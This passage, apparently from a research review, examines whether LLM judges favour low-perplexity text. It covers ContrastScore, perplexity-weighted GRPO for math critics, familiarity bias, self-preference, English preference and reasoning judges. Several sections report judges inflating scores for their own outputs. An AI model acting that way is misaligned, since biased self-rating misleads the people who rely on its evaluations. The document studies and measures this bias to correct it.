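| Dataset | Llama 8B alone | Llama, averaged | Llama, ContrastScore | Qwen 7B alone | Qwen, averaged | Qwen, ContrastScore |
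|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.381 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.329 |
| QAGS-XSUM | 0.267 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.373 | 0.345 | 0.353 |
| MQM22 | 0.297 | 0.222 | 0.106 | 0.441 | 0.358 | 0.272 |
| MQM23 | 0.352 | 0.229 | 0.137 | 0.463 | 0.381 | 0.287 |

ContrastScore reduced the bias in every case. Simple averaging achieved part of this reduction and did slightly better than ContrastScore for Qwen on QAGS-XSUM. For the Llama pair, the average correlation with human scores also rose, from 0.406 to 0.463 for summaries and from 0.465 to 0.483 for translations. Wang and colleagues note that the best specialised measures for these tasks still perform better.

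Larger models were not reliably less biased when used alone. On MQM23, BiasScore rose with size in both model families. In the Llama family, it rose from 0.212 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.352 for the 8-billion-parameter model. On MQM22, it fell from 0.342 to 0.297 between the same two Llama models.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those for prompted judges, because a score made from likelihood necessarily follows likelihood. If the judge's score is the log-likelihood itself, the simplified formula for BiasScore reduces to √((1 − r) / 2), where r is the score's correlation with human scores. BiasScore is then 0.5 at r = 0.5, falls automatically as agreement with humans improves, and reaches zero only at r = 1. The values in the table are mostly lower than this formula gives, possibly because the likelihood scores and human scores have different spreads. ContrastScore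 is not purely a likelihood score, so its lower BiasScores are somewhat informative, but they don't show that the method would correct a model prompted to write a score.

### Training critics of mathematical solutions

In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) train the judge itself. Their judges read a worked solution to a mathematical problem, decide whether it is correct and identify the first mistake. Errors are easier to define here than in scores for fluency, because a solution's correctness doesn't depend on what human raters think of its style.

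Tian and colleagues built a test set of 1,890 solutions, half of them correct, written by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). For each problem, the set contains one solution from each model, and all three reach the same final answer. The same three models then acted as critics. To measure a critic's leniency, Tian and colleagues subtracted the percentage of correct solutions it rejected from the percentage of wrong solutions it accepted. They call the result the balance indicator, which is positive for a lenient critic and negative for a harsh one.

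For each critic, Tian and colleagues sorted the solutions into ten groups by perplexity. The balance indicator fell as perplexity rose, and the trend was statistically significant for all three critics. So a critic was more likely to judge a solution wrong if the text had high perplexity. The indicator counts the critic's errors on correct and wrong solutions separately, so the trend isn't simply due to high-perplexity solutions containing more mistakes. But the solutions also differed in other ways, such as layout and difficulty, and the researchers did not vary perplexity by itself.

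One remedy modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In ordinary GRPO, a critic model writes several critiques of the same solution, and each earns a reward for a correct verdict and, if the solution is wrong, for locating the first error. Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

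The perplexity-aware version multiplies the size of each adjustment by a weight:

- For a verdict of "correct", the weight is the solution's perplexity divided by the average perplexity of solutions that received this verdict.
- For a verdict of "wrong", it is the average for solutions judged wrong divided by the solution's perplexity.

If both averages are 2, accepting a solution with a perplexity of 3 has a weight of 1.5, while rejecting it has a weight of 0.67. For a solution with a perplexity of 1.5, the weights are 0.75 and 1.33. Training therefore gives the most weight to verdicts that go against the critic's usual preference. The rewards still depend on whether the verdict is correct, so the critic isn't encouraged to accept every surprising solution. A second change averages the training signal separately for correct and wrong solutions, then gives the two averages equal weight.

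The next table shows average results on the test set. Imbalance is the size of the balance indicator, ignoring its sign.

| Critic | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: ordinary GRPO | Accuracy: perplexity-aware | Imbalance: untrained | Imbalance: ordinary GRPO | Imbalance: perplexity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 64.7% | 74.8% | 79.8% | 34.4 | 35.2 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.1% | 75.6% | 77.9% | 21.7 | 36.6 | 16.8 |
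| Mistral | 52.4% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 84.7 | 32.7 | 24.7 |

Ordinary training produced most of the gain in accuracy but also made all three critics too harsh. The perplexity-aware version made them more balanced and added five percentage points of accuracy for Qwen2, though only 0.4 for Mistral. On ProcessBench, a public test in which models look for the first error in a solution, Tian and colleagues report average gains over ordinary GRPO of 4.3 points for Qwen2, 3.7 for Llama 3.1 and 1.4 for Mistral.

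When Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2 with the perplexity weights alone, accuracy was 78.5% and imbalance 24.1. With separate averaging alone, the critic was more balanced than with the full method but clearly less accurate. So the weights account for much of the extra accuracy, and the averaging accounts for a good deal of the better balance.

Overall balance is also an indirect measure of whether perplexity still influences the verdicts, because a critic could accept too many predictable solutions, reject too many surprising ones, and still have a balance indicator of zero. Tian and colleagues provide more direct evidence by tracking the shares of low-, medium- and high-perplexity solutions judged correct during training. These shares were closer together with the perplexity-aware method than with ordinary GRPO. Repeating the analysis by tenths on the trained critics would show how much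 of the original trend remains.

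## Whether likelihood explains judges' other preferences

LLM judges also tend to favour familiar-sounding text, their own text and text in English. Likelihood could explain all of these preferences, since a model usually assigns such text a high probability.

### Familiarity bias

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) named judges' preference for low-perplexity text "familiarity bias" in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They used SummEval, which contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. They grouped the summaries by GPT-4's ratings, then again by human experts' ratings, and calculated each group's average perplexity. They did the same for the articles. The table shows their results for coherence.

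| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, GPT-4's groups | Summary perplexity, experts' groups | Article perplexity, GPT-4's groups | Article perplexity, experts' groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those the experts rated 5. Between ratings of 2 and 5, average perplexity fell by 2.81 when GPT-4 gave the ratings, but by only 0.44 when the experts did.

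This design is less direct than BiasScore, which uses the gap between the judge's score and the human score for each text. Group averages also depend on how each rater uses the scale. Suppose GPT-4 and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order, but GPT-4 reserved 2 and 5 for extreme cases. The average perplexities of GPT-4's top and bottom groups would be further apart than the experts', even though GPT-4 had no stronger preference for predictable text.

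The article figures are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 gave lower ratings to summaries of less predictable articles, while the experts' ratings had no clear relation to the article's perplexity. Using the scale differently couldn't have created that relation. GPT-4 may have been responding to the perplexity itself or to something that goes with it, such as an unusual topic.

Perplexity adjusts for length, so text length is less likely to explain these results than to explain a BiasScore. But the perplexities came from text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, and may differ from the ones GPT-4 would give.

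In another test, Stureborg and colleagues removed the article from the prompt and had GPT-3.5 rate only the summaries. Its relevance ratings still correlated with the experts' at 0.18, down from 0.33 with the article, even though relevance depends on the article. The judge must have relied on features of the summary alone. Likelihood could be one of those features, but the test doesn't identify them.

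### The case for explaining self-preference by likelihood

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it generated. Ohi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it might be a form of likelihood bias. A model tends to assign high likelihood to its own text, so a judge that overrates likely text will overrate its own, even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own. If this is the whole explanation, a judge should treat its own text and another model's text alike when their perplexities are equal.

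Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether likelihood explains why judges favor their own answers. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. They first measured self-preference in eight judges, and GPT-4 had the most. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.520, is its self-preference score.

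That score probably exaggerates the bias. People chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs (87.6%), and GPT-4 chose it only slightly more often, in 2,012 (89.9%). Even a judge with no self-preference can get a high score when one model's answers are usually better. Suppose the judge's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and the judge and the human voters each independently pick the better answer 92% of the time. The score would be 0.52, because most of the votes for the other answer are human mistakes.

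For six open models, Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer. Four of the six judges (Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Koala 13B and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model) favored lower-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The researchers also separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. At similar perplexity differences, these four judges chose their own text about as often as they chose other models' text.

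Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists because judges prefer more familiar text. But only two of the four models, Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B, had a clear self-preference. The Pythia model favoured low-perplexity text and assigned lower perplexity to its own answers, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. The negative score may be another effect of the measure, which tends to fall below zero for models whose answers are usually worse.

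The researchers couldn't test GPT-4 this way because its perplexities were unavailable. They added judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, whose choices also followed perplexity more than people's did. The dataset had no human votes on these models' own answers, so this result concerns familiarity bias and not self-preference.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that style may affect GPT-4's preferences. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5's gave the list almost immediately. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 may have favoured an answer that followed the policies it had learned in training. That preference is hard to separate from the effect of likelihood, because the same training makes such answers more probable.

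### Evidence that likelihood is not the whole explanation

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that give yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria, such as whether a program passes a particular test. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the average rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For example, GPT-5 wrongly marked 38.0% of failed tests as passed when judging its own programs, but an average of 1.9% when judging unrelated models' programs, a ratio of about 20.

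To check the role of perplexity, the researchers used nine judges with publicly available weights. They sorted the outputs into quarters by perplexity under each judge and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. If likelihood fully explained self-preference, these ratios should be close to 1. Few of the judges' own outputs fell into the higher-perplexity quarters, so only the lowest quarter gives reliable figures. The table compares these figures with a simple average of the nine judges' overall ratios, though the two are only roughly comparable.

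| Benchmark | Material | Average overall ratio | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Computer programs | 1.8 | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 1.0 | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) |
| IFEval | Tasks with simple instructions, such as "no commas" | 1.1 | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) |

LiveCodeBench is the strongest evidence that something besides perplexity contributes. On HealthBench, the nine judges had almost no self-preference on average, so there was little to explain. On IFEval, the ratio in the lowest quarter was not above 1, which is what the likelihood explanation predicts.

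Likelihood could still explain part of the LiveCodeBench result, because a quarter of the outputs covers a range of perplexities, and a judge's own programs may be the most predictable ones in that range. A finer method is to include likelihood directly in the statistical model, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does when studying judges' preference for models from their own family. GPT-5 was not among the nine judges, so the judge with the largest self-preference again went untested.

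Pombal and colleagues also had each judge guess whether it had written an output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't, so recognition predicted self-preference well. But a judge might recognise its own text partly by its low perplexity, in which case recognition and likelihood are not entirely separate explanations.

Other researchers question how much self-preference there is to explain. A judge that answered a mathematics problem wrongly may vote for its own answer only because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and repeat the comparison. They count only the judge's extra support for its own answer as self-preference.

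On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being the better answer, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33%, about 5 points less than it gave other models'. Both judges would appear to have some self-preference if their ratings of other models' wrong answers were not used as a baseline, but only Qwen2.5-72B shows it when they are.

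Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the apparent bias to judges' uncertainty on questions that are difficult for them, though some bias remained, especially in larger models.

Their study bears on the likelihood explanation, although it doesn't measure likelihood. A judge usually assigns its own answer a higher probability than another model's, so likelihood bias should give its own answer extra support. In many of the experiments, the judge's own answer got no extra support. Either likelihood had little influence on those verdicts, or the judge assigned the two wrong answers about the same probability.

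*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges scored their own selections and those of other models, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. They argue that familiarity was not a substantial cause in this setting, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. In a second experiment, they labelled identical material as the judge's own or as another model's, and the labels changed the scores, an effect that differences in wording can't explain.

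### Preference for major languages

A judge that prefers English answers might do so because it assigns them lower perplexity. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (January 2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Each of seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. Most tended to favour the English answer, despite instructions to ignore language.

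A short answer from a dataset can have high perplexity merely because its style differs from the model's usual style. To control for this, the researchers collected each model's natural response to the question, had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in that style, and calculated perplexity over only the words that stated the answer.

When M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, compared English answers with Chinese ones, its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring these figures suggests that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

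Zhou and colleagues also compared two regression models. One predicted the judge's preference from perplexity alone, and the other also used the language the answers were written in. Including the language improved the predictions, most for low-resource languages (those with little training text) such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

The researchers warn that their perplexity figures may be noisy, since they could not fully match the models' styles or check all of GPT-4.1's rewrites by hand. Noise weakens the measured link with perplexity, so some of perplexity's effect may show up in the regression as an effect of language. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages, because models typically split words in less common languages into more tokens. In the perplexity analysis, the researchers did not consider how reasoning before a verdict might change the results.

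Poor comprehension could also contribute. When both answers were in Yoruba or Swahili, two of the judges performed close to chance. A judge might reject a Yoruba answer because it can't assess whether the answer is right, rather than because it prefers predictable wording.

Comparing texts within one language avoids some of these difficulties. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired human-written texts with machine-translated versions in 30 languages. GPT-4o's preference for the machine versions was strongest in low-resource languages. Judges tended to choose the machine version when it was easier to predict from an English translation than the human version was. But they also favoured texts whose internal representations were closer to English, so the correlation doesn't show that predictability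 caused the preference.

### Does low perplexity cause higher scores?

The studies so far mostly compare texts that differ in more than perplexity. Wang, Dai and colleagues (*Perplexity-Trap*, 2025) tried to isolate its effect in search models, which score how relevant a document is to a query. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity but almost the same meaning. Human annotators checked the quality of the rewrites.

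ANCE, a search model, gave more predictable rewrites higher relevance scores on average. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was below −0.8 on all three datasets, but it was calculated from averages for each temperature, which hide most of the variation between individual documents.

Small changes in meaning could still affect the scores, so the researchers also used a two-stage regression. They first predicted each document's perplexity only from its source, human or LLM, then used the predicted perplexity to estimate the effect on relevance. With two sources, this amounts to dividing the difference in average relevance by the difference in average perplexity. If LLM versions averaged 5 points lower in perplexity and 0.5 points higher in relevance, the estimated effect would be −0.1 per point of perplexity.

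Across six search models and three datasets, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, ten of them significantly. The method assumes that an LLM's rewriting affects relevance only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes a document clearer or brings its main topic forward, that benefit would wrongly count as an effect of perplexity. The temperature experiment is less exposed to this problem because it compares LLM rewrites with one another.

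Most of these search models are small and based on BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. They turn the query and the document into lists of numbers and calculate how similar these are. Wang, Dai and colleagues explain the effect by an overlap between training to fill in missing words and training to match documents with queries. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to prompted LLM judges, which generate a verdict instead of calculating similarity. Varying the temperature could still supply the texts for the rewriting test of LLM judges suggested earlier.

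### Judges that reason before scoring

No published 2026 study appears to directly test likelihood bias in current reasoning judges, which work through a problem before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that reasoning made judges more robust to six other biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position.

Results for self-preference are less encouraging. When Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason step by step, self-preference fell in some cases but rose in others, particularly for Qwen models. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high changed its ratio only from 1.71 to 1.60, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.56 at low effort and 1.63 at high effort.

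*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It compares stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. A panel of LLM judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while human votes on individual qualities favoured the reasoning models only 58% of the time. Yet the reasoning models' stories were less probable (had higher perplexity) under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, so likelihood can't easily explain the panel's preference. That preference was partly associated with surface style. The judges could still have a likelihood bias that was too weak to outweigh their preference for that style.
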